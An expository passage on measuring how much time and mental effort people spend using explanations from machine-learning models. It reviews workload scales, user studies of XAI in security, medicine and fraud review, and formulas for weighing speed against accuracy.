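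Like any rating given after a block of tasks, a NASA-TLX score covers all of them together, and people may remember the last or worst task most clearly. The score also combines the effort of reading an explanation with the effort of the task itself, and separating the two requires a comparison with a baseline.

### The Paas scale

In 1992 Fred Paas, who studied how people learn, introduced a much shorter instrument. After a task, people rate how much mental effort they invested on a nine-point scale from "very, very low" to "very, very high". This takes a few seconds, so researchers can repeat it after every explanation and see whether effort falls with practice or whether a particular chart was hard work. They cannot tell from a single rating whether people struggled with the content, the presentation or time pressure.

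The wording of the question matters because effort and difficulty are different. A developer who glances at a list of a thousand attributions and gives up has put little effort into a very difficult task. After each egg, Chakraborty and colleagues asked participants how difficult the task had been, on a scale from 1 to 7. They used the answers mostly to compare the eggs with one another. These ratings would be a poor substitute for the Paas question about effort if an explanation made people give up.

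### When time and reported effort disagree

Security analysts must quickly decide which of many automatic alerts point to a real attack. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) recorded time and workload while 12 analysts and 12 students sorted simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false alarms. An AI gave a recommendation for each alert, with one of four types of explanation. Each participant handled four alerts with each type, in a rotating order. One type was a counterfactual panel, which sometimes had sliders for trying out other values.

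| | Confidence bar | Written reasons | Counterfactual | Confidence bar with optional reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per alert (seconds) | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| NASA-TLX (0 to 100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |

Written reasons were the fastest, but the confidence bar had the lowest workload. That mismatch may be due to chance, since Rajhans reports no significant difference in workload between the two. The mismatch is clearer for counterfactuals, which took less than three seconds longer than the confidence bar but were rated 21 points more demanding. Someone who looked only at the times would conclude that counterfactuals required almost no extra effort. Over a shift with hundreds of alerts, that workload could wear analysts down, though Rajhans did not test anyone for that long. Every condition included an explanation,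 so the study couldn't test whether any of the four types saved time or effort overall. Rajhans advises caution about the statistics because there were only 24 participants.

Time and effort ratings can differ because a minute of waiting is much less tiring than a minute of comparing columns of numbers. An explanation can also require hard thinking for a short time, as the counterfactuals seem to have done.

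Success also affects the ratings. The egg cooks learned after every attempt how close they had come, and they succeeded nearly twice as often with explanations. Work that ends well may seem easier afterward, so relief may account for part of the drop in reported effort. Interest can have a similar effect. The sleep scorers rated the AI's help as more useful with explanations (9.0 out of 10, against 7.4), although they took far longer with them.

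The temporal demand scale measures how rushed people felt, not how long they took. Somebody with no deadline can spend an hour on a task without feeling rushed. In the egg study, temporal demand hardly changed, but we can't tell from this whether people finished sooner.

### Behaviour and bodily signals

Researchers can also look for signs of effort while people use an explanation by giving them a secondary task, such as pressing a key whenever they hear a tone. If participants react more slowly or miss more tones than usual, the explanation is probably taking up more of their attention. The method doesn't depend on memory or self-knowledge, but the tones interrupt the work, and some people will neglect the explanation to catch them. It suits simplified laboratory tasks better than real debugging sessions.

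An eye tracker records where people look and for how long. Frequent jumps between a chart and its legend suggest that readers can't remember what the colours mean. A part of the explanation that nobody looks at can't have helped. A long gaze may mean interest or confusion. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also widen when the screen gets darker, so it is hard to compare the effort of reading a dark heatmap with that of reading a bright table.

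Heart rate, sweating and brain activity change with mental effort, but also with stress, movement and caffeine, and the equipment needs calibrating for each person. Unlike a rating given at the end of a task, these signals can show when during the task mental effort rose. For most studies of explanations, they are worth the trouble only if the researchers want to know that timing.

Interaction logs are easier to collect and don't interrupt participants. Rajhans recorded participants' clicks, the panels they opened and the time they spent on each explanation. They inspected the counterfactuals for 7.2 seconds per alert, about a third of the total time. Forty-two percent said they had glanced at the confidence bar but rarely inspected the details, which may help explain its low workload. Logs can show whether people opened an explanation, but not whether they were thinking about it while it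 was open.

### What studies leave out

Of the four studies of explanations described here, only one recorded time, reported workload and a result with a correct answer.

| | Time | Workload rating | Checkable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraft and colleagues | Per phase | No | Agreement with other scorers |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | No, only attempts | NASA-TLX | Perfect eggs |
| Truss and colleagues | Per page | No | No, only self-rated understanding |
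| Rajhans | Per alert | NASA-TLX | Correct decisions |

In healthcare, where staff have little time to spare, most evaluations of explanations also concentrate on understanding, trust and performance, according to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025). The review cites an earlier survey that identified four commonly accepted criteria: performance, appropriate trust, satisfaction with the explanation and fidelity to the model. Mental effort is not among them, and time counts only if researchers treat it as part of performance.

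Many papers report neither time nor effort. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues examined 274 papers on healthcare applications and kept 82 for their review. They excluded 84 because nobody had tested the system with users, 39 because the researchers had not evaluated the explanation itself, and 19 because the description of the user study lacked necessary details. Readers will often find no usable figure for how long clinicians need for a particular kind of explanation.

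### The minimum to record

Computers can log times without taking up any of the participants' time, and one effort question adds a few seconds per task. A study of explanations for debugging should therefore report at least the following, for the explanation and for a baseline without it:

- **Results.** How many faults people found and corrected, and how often they raised a false alarm.
- **Clock.** When it started and stopped, with the time spent waiting for computation listed separately.
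- **Conditions.** What researchers told participants about speed, how they paid them, and any time limit.
- **Failures.** How many people gave up or ran out of time, and how long they had worked by then.
- **Times.** The median, the mean and the spread, together with the rule for excluding outliers.
- **Practice.** The order of the tasks and the time for each one, with half the participants starting on the baseline.
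- **Effort.** A Paas rating after each task, or the averages of all six NASA-TLX scales with a note on which end of the performance scale means success.

Researchers can calculate a single efficiency index from these figures, but readers can't recover the minutes from the index alone.

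## How can cost and correctness be weighed together?

Anyone who combines time and accuracy into a single number has to decide how much accuracy a minute is worth. The usual formulas weigh the two differently, so the choice of formula can change which tool scores best on the same results.

Suppose the bank's developer has a queue of suspicious cases, each caused by a different fault, and can work through them in three ways. With no aid, she finds 60% of the faults and spends 8 minutes on each case. With explanation tool A, she finds 80% and spends 10 minutes, and with tool B, she finds 90% and spends 20 minutes. The times are averages over all cases, including those where she finds nothing.

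### The speed–accuracy trade-off

The developer's results may partly reflect how careful she is with each tool, since people can trade speed for accuracy. Psychologists often describe this trade-off with the diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of two answers. Clearer evidence makes answers faster and more accurate, while a higher threshold makes them more accurate but slower. An explanation that makes a fault easier to see should act like clearer evidence. If a tool only makes people more cautious, telling them to take more care might have the same effect without the tool.

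*Combining speed and accuracy to control for speed-accuracy trade-offs(?)* (Liesefeld and Janczyk, 2018) used this model to simulate people whose caution could be set exactly. In one example, two groups had equally clear evidence and differed only in their threshold. The cautious group took 624 milliseconds per answer and got 98% right, while the hasty group took 353 milliseconds and got 71% right. Which group looks better at the task therefore depends on whether they are judged on accuracy alone or time alone.

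Tool B could owe its 90% to the same effect. Researchers can check by giving users of both tools the same time limit and repeating the test with several limits. If people with tool A also find 90% of faults when they have to spend 20 minutes, tool B has no advantage. Testing several limits takes many more tasks or participants than a single comparison, which is one reason to look for a formula instead.

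### Both figures side by side

The simplest solution is to report accuracy and time separately. In *Conceptions Of Efficiency*, Hoffman and Schraw (2010) compare three ways of calculating efficiency in research on learning and recommend using multiple measures in the same study. If one tool is both faster and more accurate, the two figures are enough to choose it. In the bank's case, each gain in accuracy takes extra time, so the two figures alone don't show which tool to use.

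A developer can weigh time against correctness by calculating how many extra minutes a tool takes for each extra fault it finds. Over 100 cases, tool A takes 200 minutes longer than no aid and finds 20 more faults, or 10 minutes for each extra fault. Tool B takes 1,000 minutes longer than tool A and finds 10 more faults, or 100 minutes for each. The developer still has to decide whether finding another fault is worth 100 minutes.

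Testing time and accuracy separately also gives researchers two chances of a false positive, so they need a stricter standard for each test. Liesefeld and Janczyk mention this as one argument for choosing a combined score in advance.

### Correct answers per hour

Dividing the number of correct answers by the total time gives a rate that anyone can understand. (When people correct a classifier by hand, researchers can count actions instead of hours.)

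| | No aid | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in an 8-hour day | 60 | 48 | 24 |
| Faults found in the day | 36 | 38.4 | 21.6 |
| Faults found per hour | 4.5 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Minutes per fault found | 13.3 | 12.5 | 22.2 |

Tool A ranks first by faults found per hour, and tool B, the most accurate, ranks last by a wide margin. However, this rate doesn't count the faults the developer misses. If she glanced at each case for one minute and found 15% of the faults, she would find nine an hour, almost twice as many as with tool A, but by the end of the day she would have missed 408 faults in cases she had supposedly checked.

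The rate of correct answers also depends on how cautious people are. In the simulated example, the hasty group was no better at the task than the cautious group, but it gave 29% more correct answers per second (2.02 versus 1.57).

### Time divided by accuracy

The inverse efficiency score is the average time for correct answers divided by the proportion of answers that are correct. A lower score is better. In *Combining Speed and Accuracy in Cognitive Psychology*, Bruyer and Brysbaert (2011) give the example of a person who takes 652 milliseconds and gets 5% of answers wrong, which gives a score of 652 / 0.95 = 686.

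If missed faults take the developer as long as the ones she finds, her inverse efficiency scores equal the minutes per fault found in the table. The ranking then matches the one by faults per hour, because minutes per fault is 60 divided by faults per hour. The two rankings can differ when failures take longer than successes. Of the ten developers described earlier who shared a method, five found the phone fault in 20 minutes and five searched for an hour without finding it. Their inverse efficiency score is 20 / 0.5 = 40 minutes, but together they spent 400 minutes to find the fault five times, which is 80 minutes per success.

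Bruyer and Brysbaert advise against relying on the score alone, though they had hoped to recommend it. They applied it to a French database of 38,335 words, in which people had decided whether strings of letters were real words. Word frequency explained 33% of the variation in response times but only 12% of the variation in the score. Dividing by accuracy had added noise, because a couple of chance errors can change the score a lot when there are few answers per condition. The score did as well as plain response time only for words that at least 90% of people got right. They suggest not using it below that level, which two of the developer's three ways of working don't reach.

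Townsend and Ashby, who proposed the score in 1978, warned against using it when there is a speed–accuracy trade-off, which is when researchers most want a combined score.

### Standardised performance minus effort

Time may matter less to a team than how tired the work leaves people. Paas and van Merriënboer (1993), in *The Efficiency of Instructional Conditions*, combined performance with reported mental effort:

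efficiency = (standardised performance − standardised effort) / √2

To standardise a score, researchers subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. This puts performance, measured in per cent, and effort, measured on a nine-point scale, in the same unit. On a graph of standardised performance against standardised effort, conditions whose two scores are equal lie on a diagonal line, where efficiency is zero. The formula gives a condition's distance from that line, and the √2 comes from measuring it at a right angle.

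Suppose the developer rates her effort at 5 with no aid, 4 with tool A and 6 with tool B. The table standardises the three averages for simplicity, but a study would usually start from individual scores.

| | No aid | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised performance | −1.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Standardised effort | 0.0 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| Efficiency | −0.9 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

Tool A ranks first again, but tool B now ranks above working without an aid, although it finds far fewer faults per hour. The formula accounts for time only if the performance score includes it.

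The main weakness is that every score depends on what else is in the comparison. If the developer drops the no-aid condition, tool A is one standard deviation below average on both performance and effort, and tool B is one above average on both, so each has an efficiency of exactly zero. They would still tie if tool B found 81% of faults, or all of them. With individual scores the tie would be less exact, but the formula would still give one standard deviation of performance the same weight as one of effort, however much each matters to the bank.

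The balanced integration score, which Liesefeld helped to devise, has almost the same form: it subtracts standardised time from standardised accuracy. Of the four combined scores that Liesefeld and Janczyk simulated, it was the least sensitive to caution, and it detected real differences in ability, as the others did. The hasty and cautious groups both scored zero on it, but that tie is partly due to arithmetic, like the one between tools A and B. When Liesefeld and Janczyk compared three groups that differed only in caution, the balanced score still showed a significant difference in roughly 50 to 60% of the simulated experiments, while the other scores almost always did. The balanced score can help test whether a tool does more than make people slower and more careful, but the bank can't use it to decide whether 10 extra minutes are worth a 10-point gain.

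### Effort, time and accuracy in one index

Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, extended the effort formula to include time. The study recruited 271 medical students online and analysed the answers of 246. Each student judged whether patients had COVID-19 from six chest X-rays, one per condition. Five of the six conditions included an explanation of how a neural network had classified the image. The network classified about 96% of validation images correctly.

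The last column of the table gives Herm's index, and the column before it is calculated from the study's results.

| Explanation | Median effort (1 to 7) | Correct | Average time (seconds) | Correct answers per hour | Published index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 72.6 | 24 | −0.34 |
| "How": the model's overall logic | 5 | 55% | 51.7 | 38 | −0.15 |
| "How-to": a change that would alter the output | 5 | 65% | 49.8 | 47 | −0.11 |
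| "What-else": similar images | 4 | 68% | 60.1 | 41 | −0.08 |
| "Why": the area that mattered to the model | 2 | 87% | 34.5 | 91 | 0.34 |
| "Why-not": why the model rejected the other answer | 3 | 81% | 38.9 | 75 | 0.23 |

The "why" explanation had the best result on all three measures, so it ranks first whichever index is used. The choice of index affects only the middle of the ranking. Students gave more correct answers per hour with "how-to" explanations than with similar images, but similar images have the higher published score because they took less effort.

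The size of the gain calls for some caution. With two possible answers, 49% is about what guessing would give, so the students apparently could not read these X-rays unaided. Experienced radiologists would have less to gain. Each condition also used only two images, one from an infected patient and one from a healthy one, although Herm asked a physician to check that the tasks were equally difficult. The study did not test whether students noticed when the network was wrong. Many of the correct answers may have come from following an accurate model, and Herm raises overreliance as a possibility, especially with simple explanations such as "why".

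The index itself also has a problem. As printed, the formula is

index = (standardised performance × standardised time, reversed − standardised effort) / √2

where the reversal gives faster answers higher values. Standardised scores below the average are negative, and two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. A student who was one standard deviation below average on both accuracy and speed would get −1 × −1 = 1 for that part of the formula. A student who was one above average on both would also get 1. Slow and wrong would count the same as fast and right.

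The published scores probably avoid this problem. With standardised values, the "why" condition would score around 1 instead of 0.34. The published averages fit much better if Herm rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, so that a wrong answer scores zero however fast it was. But zero then no longer represents average efficiency, so a positive score does not show, as Herm claims, that performance was better than the effort would predict. For anyone reusing the index, adding the standardised scores would be better than multiplying them.

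### The information transfer rate

An accuracy of 60% is poor on a yes-or-no question but good when there are nine possible answers. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, allow for this by measuring how much information people's answers carry per second:

information transfer rate = I(H, M) / t

Here H is the person's answers, M is the model's predictions, and t is the average response time. I(H, M) is the mutual information between H and M, which is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. It equals the sum of p(h, m) × log₂[p(h, m) / (p(h) p(m))] over all pairs of an answer h and a prediction m. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equal odds. Random guesses carry no information about the model's predictions, even when people make them quickly.

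To apply this to the bank, suppose that half the cases contain no fault, that the developer judges sound and faulty cases equally well, and that M stands for the true answers. Her judgement then carries 0.03 bits per case at 60% correct, 0.28 at 80% and 0.53 at 90%. Per hour, she gains 0.2 bits with no aid, 1.7 with tool A and 1.6 with tool B. Tool A still ranks first, but tool B is now almost equal to it, and working without an aid, which had nearly tied for first, is now far below both.

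Schmidt and Biessmann asked online workers to sort book descriptions into nine categories and to judge whether film reviews were positive. The workers never saw the model's prediction. Some saw three highlighted words, chosen by either LIME or COVAR. LIME removes words at random and measures how the prediction changes. COVAR is a simpler method that picks words that tend to appear with the predicted category.

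| | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books: correct | 61.7% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| Books: seconds | 8.67 | 8.10 | 8.12 |
| Books: bits per second, true category | 0.165 | 0.187 | 0.197 |
| Reviews: correct | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Reviews: seconds | 8.91 | 7.18 | 6.66 |
| Reviews: bits per second, true label | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| Reviews: bits per second, model's prediction | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.072 |

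The paper concludes that explanations can more than double productivity, because the rate for the true labels of reviews rose by 113% with COVAR. The number of correct answers per hour rose by about 45%. Both calculations are right, but the 113% increase doesn't mean that people produced twice as many correct labels in the same time.

The definition based on the model's predictions is seriously flawed for debugging because people score higher when they repeat the model's mistakes. With COVAR, for example, workers' answers about reviews carried more information about the model's predictions (0.072 bits per second) than about the truth (0.060). Schmidt and Biessmann divide the first rate by the second to measure trust, and interpret the result, about 1.2, as overtrust. They add that this ratio accounts for the time people spend, but the time cancels out if both rates use the same average. *Are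 we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) objects that the ratio measures agreement with the model rather than reliance on it, since a worker could reach the same wrong answer alone. It suggests letting people choose, for each task, whether to rely on themselves or on the model.

Even when calculated against the true answers, mutual information treats all errors as equally bad. It also gives the maximum score to someone who always swaps "faulty" and "sound", because anyone who knew about the swap could work out the truth from their answers.

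### Net value in money

The bank can set the weights itself by putting a price on both time and missed faults. The expected cost of a case is then

cost = minutes × price per minute + chance of a miss × cost of a missed fault

At $1.50 a minute, labour costs $12 per case with no aid, $15 with tool A and $30 with tool B.

| Cost of a missed fault | No aid | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $16 | $17 | $31 |
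| $100 | $52 | $35 | $40 |
| $150 | $72 | $45 | $45 |
| $500 | $212 | $115 | $80 |

Tool A becomes worthwhile once a missed fault costs more than $15, and tool B becomes the better choice above $150. These thresholds are the earlier figures of 10 and 100 minutes per extra fault, multiplied by $1.50 per minute.

This calculation uses cost per case, which is the right measure when the number of cases is fixed and the bank can pay for as many minutes as they take, as in an audit of 100 declined applications. If the developer instead has eight hours and more cases than she can check, labour costs $720 whichever tool she uses, so the right measure is faults found per hour. She should then use tool A, which finds the most, even if a missed fault costs $10,000.

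Many real queues lie in between. With 27 cases in a day, tools A and B would both find 21.6 faults. Tool B finds more when the queue is shorter, and tool A finds more when it is longer. The developer could also use both tools. With 30 cases, she could use tool A on 12 and tool B on 18, finish in exactly eight hours and expect to find 25.8 faults, compared with 24 using tool A alone.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to estimate the cost of a missed fault, which may include complaints, fines or harm to customers. The result is also sensitive to small errors in measured accuracy. If tool B's true advantage is 5 percentage points instead of 10, it pays off only once a missed fault costs $300. Reporting the missed-fault cost at which the decision changes is therefore safer than reporting a single net value.

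### Measures from the job itself

Online shops already have to put a price on errors when they look for fraud. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which three professional analysts reviewed real transactions from one large merchant. They could approve a transaction, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

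The researchers measured errors by "percent dollar regret", the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have brought in. They assumed that a good customer's future purchases are worth three times the current one, so correctly approving a genuine $100 order is worth $400. Declining it by mistake costs $80 on average, because half of such customers abandon the purchase and one in ten never returns. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, including penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. (The printed formula would subtract this cost from the regret, which must be a sign error.) The researchers measured time separately, adding 600 seconds for each escalation.

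Each condition covered 500 transactions. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, TreeInterpreter and LIME are all attribution methods.

| What analysts saw | Dollar regret | Average time (seconds) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% |
| Data and the model's fraud score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% |
| Same, with TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% |
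| Same, with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% |
| Same, with LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% |
| Same, with randomly chosen features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% |
| Same, with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% |

The fraud score raised accuracy by almost six points but did not appreciably reduce regret. Most of the accuracy gain came from analysts declining fewer genuine orders. They still caught about the same share of fraud (49%), and missing fraud costs more than declining a genuine order. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest regret, but its differences from the score alone were not significant.

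None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy or regret compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts about 16 and 14 seconds slower, respectively. Weighing these results doesn't require converting time into money here, because the analysts spent more time without measurably better results, although they felt more confident in their decisions.

The times depend heavily on the 600-second penalty for each escalation. Escalations account for about 35 of the 79 seconds with data alone and 13 of the 51 with the fraud score. By this rough calculation, about 22 of the 28 seconds the score saved came from fewer escalations, and only about 10 of the 16 seconds TreeSHAP added were the analysts' own time. Analysts also saw TreeSHAP before the other explanations, and the random and irrelevant ones last, so they may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by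 then.

In 2021, Jesus and colleagues tested the same three explanation methods with the same analysts and credited the explanations with a gain in accuracy. In that study, half the transactions were fraudulent instead of the actual 15%, and analysts could not escalate. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed both these conditions and the measure of success, so it is hard to tell which change led to the different result. The new measure can't fully explain it, because their study also found no significant improvement in plain accuracy from explanations.

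## What makes an explanation slow to read?

The explanation added about ten seconds to each fraud decision, but to make it quicker, a designer needs to know which of its properties slow readers down. To find out, researchers have to change one property at a time and keep the rest the same. A group at Harvard and Google did this with rule sets in 2018 and 2019. Others have since tried to predict from the explanation itself how much time and effort it takes to read, which would avoid the need to recruit readers for every new design.

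### Rules about aliens

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, wrote rules that supposedly came from a system that had studied aliens. In the recipe version, the rules described which foods an alien likes in which circumstances. In the clinical version, they described which drugs suit its symptoms. Nobody knows anything about aliens' tastes, so participants could rely only on the rules, and each question concerned a different alien. Slightly reworded, one of the paper's examples has three lines:

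- weekend and rain → sad
- chocolate or spinach → gas, which this alien hates
- sad → either vegetables with candy, or spices

Suppose it is a rainy weekend and the system recommends carrots and liquorice. The reader finds the first line and concludes that the alien is sad, then goes to the third line. The reader then checks a list beside the rules, which shows that carrots are vegetables and liquorice is candy. The second line doesn't apply because the meal contains neither spinach nor chocolate, so the recommendation fits the rules.

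This task is called verification. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) added two other tasks in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. In simulation, the reader sees only the circumstances and has to choose suitable foods. In the counterfactual task, the reader has to say whether changing one circumstance would change the verdict on the recommendation. For example, if the weekend were sunny, nothing would make this alien sad, so the carrots and liquorice would no longer follow from the rules and the answer would be yes.

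Both teams varied the length of the rule set, the number of new concepts and how often the alien's circumstances appeared in the rules. A new concept, such as "sad" in the example, is a cognitive chunk, which is information that a reader holds in mind as one item. Chunks can make things easier to remember. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are hard to memorise until someone notices CIA, FBI and NSA.

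Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of 452. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 and kept 367, excluding the others mainly for failing the practice questions. They told participants to aim for accuracy first and speed second.

The table shows how many seconds each change added to the response time for correct answers.

| Change to the rule set | 2018, recipe | 2018, clinical | 2019, recipe | 2019, clinical |
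|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Defining concepts on separate lines | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more appearance of each circumstance | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

In Lage and colleagues' 2019 study, each new concept added about six seconds and each extra line about one. For a developer who reads forty rule sets, two more concepts in each would add about eight minutes, and two more lines about a minute and a half. Repetition had no significant effect, although earlier designers of rule-learning methods had tried to reduce the overlap between rules. Lage and colleagues suggest that designers pay more attention to length and new concepts.

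Each extra line took readers more than three times as long in the 2018 study as in the 2019 study. One possible reason is that in 2019 each circumstance appeared three times regardless of the rule set's length, so readers could skip most of the added lines. The 2019 figures also average over all three tasks. A figure such as "one second per line" therefore applies only to a particular layout and task.

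In the 2019 study, either the text or the column headings must have the recipe and clinical versions swapped. Lage and colleagues write that length had a significant effect on response time only in the recipe version, but in their table the effect is significant only in the clinical version. The text and the table disagree in the same way in three other places, and the peer-reviewed version of the study, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), has the same mismatch. The main result still holds because the two columns are similar, but the study can't support a claim that length matters more when the stakes are high, or when they are low.

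Complexity had little effect on accuracy. In the 2018 experiments, people did slightly worse with longer rule sets and, in the clinical version, slightly better with more concepts. In the 2019 experiments, none of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues attribute this to the instruction to put accuracy first. When they set time limits in pilot studies, people guessed rather than run out of time, and accuracy dropped sharply.

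The type of question made more difference than most changes to the rules. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, depending on the experiment, and people usually got more of them wrong. A developer asks a counterfactual question when checking whether the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had applied online.

People's difficulty ratings largely rose with their response times. But they were paid a flat $3, which rewarded finishing quickly, and Lage and colleagues warn that this could explain the match.

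### Why naming a concept slowed people down

People took longer when the rule set defined its concepts on separate lines, by 12 to 15 seconds in the 2018 study and 8 to 13 seconds in the 2019 study. Both teams had expected names to help, because a name avoids repeating the same clause in several rules. Without the word "sad", the first and third lines of the example merge into one: weekend and rain → either vegetables with candy, or spices.

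Part of the delay comes from length, since every definition adds a line. The rule sets defined three concepts on average, and at the 2018 rate of 3.3 to 3.8 seconds a line, three more lines would add 10 or 11 seconds, most of that year's delay. At the 2019 rate they would add only about three seconds, so something else must also have slowed people down. Lage and colleagues suggest that readers prefer to find the answer in one long line rather than move between two shorter ones, or that the definitions made the rules harder to scan.

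Participants in the experiments also had little chance to benefit from named concepts. In 2019, each named concept appeared only twice after its definition, and participants had no reason to remember it for the next alien. Concepts that readers already know could work better. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster. At the bank, a reader might need a few seconds to look up "high debt" in the first rule set and no time by the fortieth. It is safest to define a new concept only if readers will see it often.

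### Counting instead of timing

A program that searches for an easily explained model can't test every candidate on people, so it usually minimises a proxy that it can count. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, give sparsity and the number of operations as examples. They used people's results to guide the search instead, and found that those results tended to favour different proxies on different datasets, so a proxy that works for one dataset may mislead on another.

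*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack et al., 2019) counts the operations needed to work out a model's output by hand. The bank's formula takes eight: three multiplications, four additions or subtractions and a comparison with zero. The study's 1,000 participants were less accurate when there were more operations. The count is easy to calculate for any model that a person could work through, but it is the same for 2 × 3 as for 0.487 × 13.62, and it doesn't reflect how the explanation presents the numbers.

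Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, counted what the reader sees in an explanation. They worked with generalised additive models, which add up a separate effect for each input. The bank's formula is a simple example in which every effect is a straight line, but effects can also be curves. For example, the score might rise with years in the job, level off and then fall. The reader gets an accurate line chart for each input, but may have to read a dozen wavy curves. A sparse linear model uses only a few inputs and gives each a single weight, drawn as a bar. It is easier to read but usually less accurate.

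Their method, COGAM, mixes the two. It drops the inputs that say least about the outcome, turns the nearly straight effects into bars and smooths the remaining curves. Doing this to different degrees produces many candidate explanations. To compare them, Abdul and colleagues divided each curve into visual chunks at its peaks and troughs, because a reader sees each rise or fall as a unit. A curve with three turning points has four chunks. The predicted load is proportional to

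chunks in curves + α × straight-line charts + β × bars

where α and β state how much a straight-line chart and a bar cost compared with one chunk of a curve.

To estimate these weights, the researchers showed each participant one of 27 explanations of a model that predicts house prices in Boston. The explanations covered 4, 8 or 12 inputs and had different shares of curves, straight lines and bars. Participants had to memorise the explanation because it disappeared before the questions. Of the 1,318 people who tried the study, 305 passed a chart-reading test and took part.

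The regression predicted the logarithm of reading time, so each extra element lengthens the time by a percentage. Assuming natural logarithms, an extra bar added about 5%, an extra straight-line chart 7% and an extra chunk in a curve 4%. Going from four bars to twelve would lengthen reading time by 47%. The regression also included age and how well people later recalled the charts, but it explained only 34% of the variation in reading time, so it is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how long a particular person will take.

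In the calibration, dividing the printed coefficients gives the published α of about 1.8, but a β of about 1.2 instead of the published 0.686. The published β seems to compare a bar with a straight-line chart rather than with a chunk. For an explanation with two four-chunk curves and five bars, the load would be 11.4 with the published β and 14.2 with the recalculated one. An error of that size could change which design looks easiest.

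Second, the data don't clearly support counting bends. In the original regression, each extra curve lengthened reading time considerably, but among explanations with the same number of curves, those with more chunks took slightly less time to read. Abdul and colleagues obtained an increase in reading time per chunk only by assuming a fixed ratio of about 3.4 chunks per curve. That ratio hardly varied in their explanations, so the effects of curves and chunks are difficult to separate. They suggest that people process several chunks of a curve together.

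Kruschel and colleagues (2024) tested bends more directly in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*. They compared several measures of a curve's shape with the mental load that 57 participants reported for 144 plots. The number of peaks and troughs predicted the ratings best, explaining 86% of their variation. This supports counting peaks and troughs to estimate how demanding a single chart seems. However, perceived load is not the same as reading time, and the 86% isn't directly comparable with COGAM's 34%.

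### Shorter reading, worse answers

Abdul and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when explanations are simplified, using four datasets (two of house prices, one of concrete strength and one of wine quality). Sometimes each reduction in cognitive load made the model less accurate. On other datasets, a mix of curves and bars was about as accurate as the full curves and about as easy to read as the bars. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, the bars alone were slightly more accurate than the curves.

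They then compared bars, full curves and a mixed explanation with 398 people, out of 1,858 who attempted the survey. (The three group sizes they give add up to only 381.) The mixed version was a favourable choice, with about the accuracy of the curves and the predicted load of the bars. People read the mixed version as quickly as the bars, and they read and remembered both better than the full curves. Self-reported mental effort did not differ, averaging 5.8 out of 7, perhaps because everyone found memorising charts hard.

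The result was less favourable when people had to use the explanation. With the charts back on the screen, participants estimated how much the predicted price would change if one input changed. Their estimates were best with the full curves, worse with the mixed version and worst with the bars. They could read two points off a curve, but with a bar they had to calculate the change from a multiplier. One participant complained of having to do "a large portion of the math".

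Abdul and colleagues say that COGAM can reduce load without reducing accuracy. This is true of the model's accuracy, but not of people's accuracy on these what-if questions. People's accuracy should matter more when choosing an explanation for debugging, because a designer who minimises reading time may only move the work to a later step. Abdul and colleagues are also inconsistent about which version people found easiest. They report a statistical result in which the bars and the mixed version were easier to understand than the curves, but in their summary they describe the bars as the least easy.

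### Simulating the reader

People take shortcuts when they read an explanation, so a count of its chunks or operations includes parts they may skip. The shortcuts available depend on the form of the explanation. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, therefore simulated the reader instead of measuring the explanation. Their program, CoXAM, works through either a list of weights or a decision tree (a branching series of questions that leads to an answer).

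Before building CoXAM, researchers asked 24 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output and while looking for a change that would reverse it. Some students multiplied and added approximately, ignoring inputs that seemed unimportant. Others skipped the arithmetic and judged from the sign of each weight and whether the value looked high or low. When students had a decision tree, they followed its branches. To reverse an output, some moved a value across a threshold in the tree, while others repeated a change they had made earlier. The researchers built seven such strategies into CoXAM.

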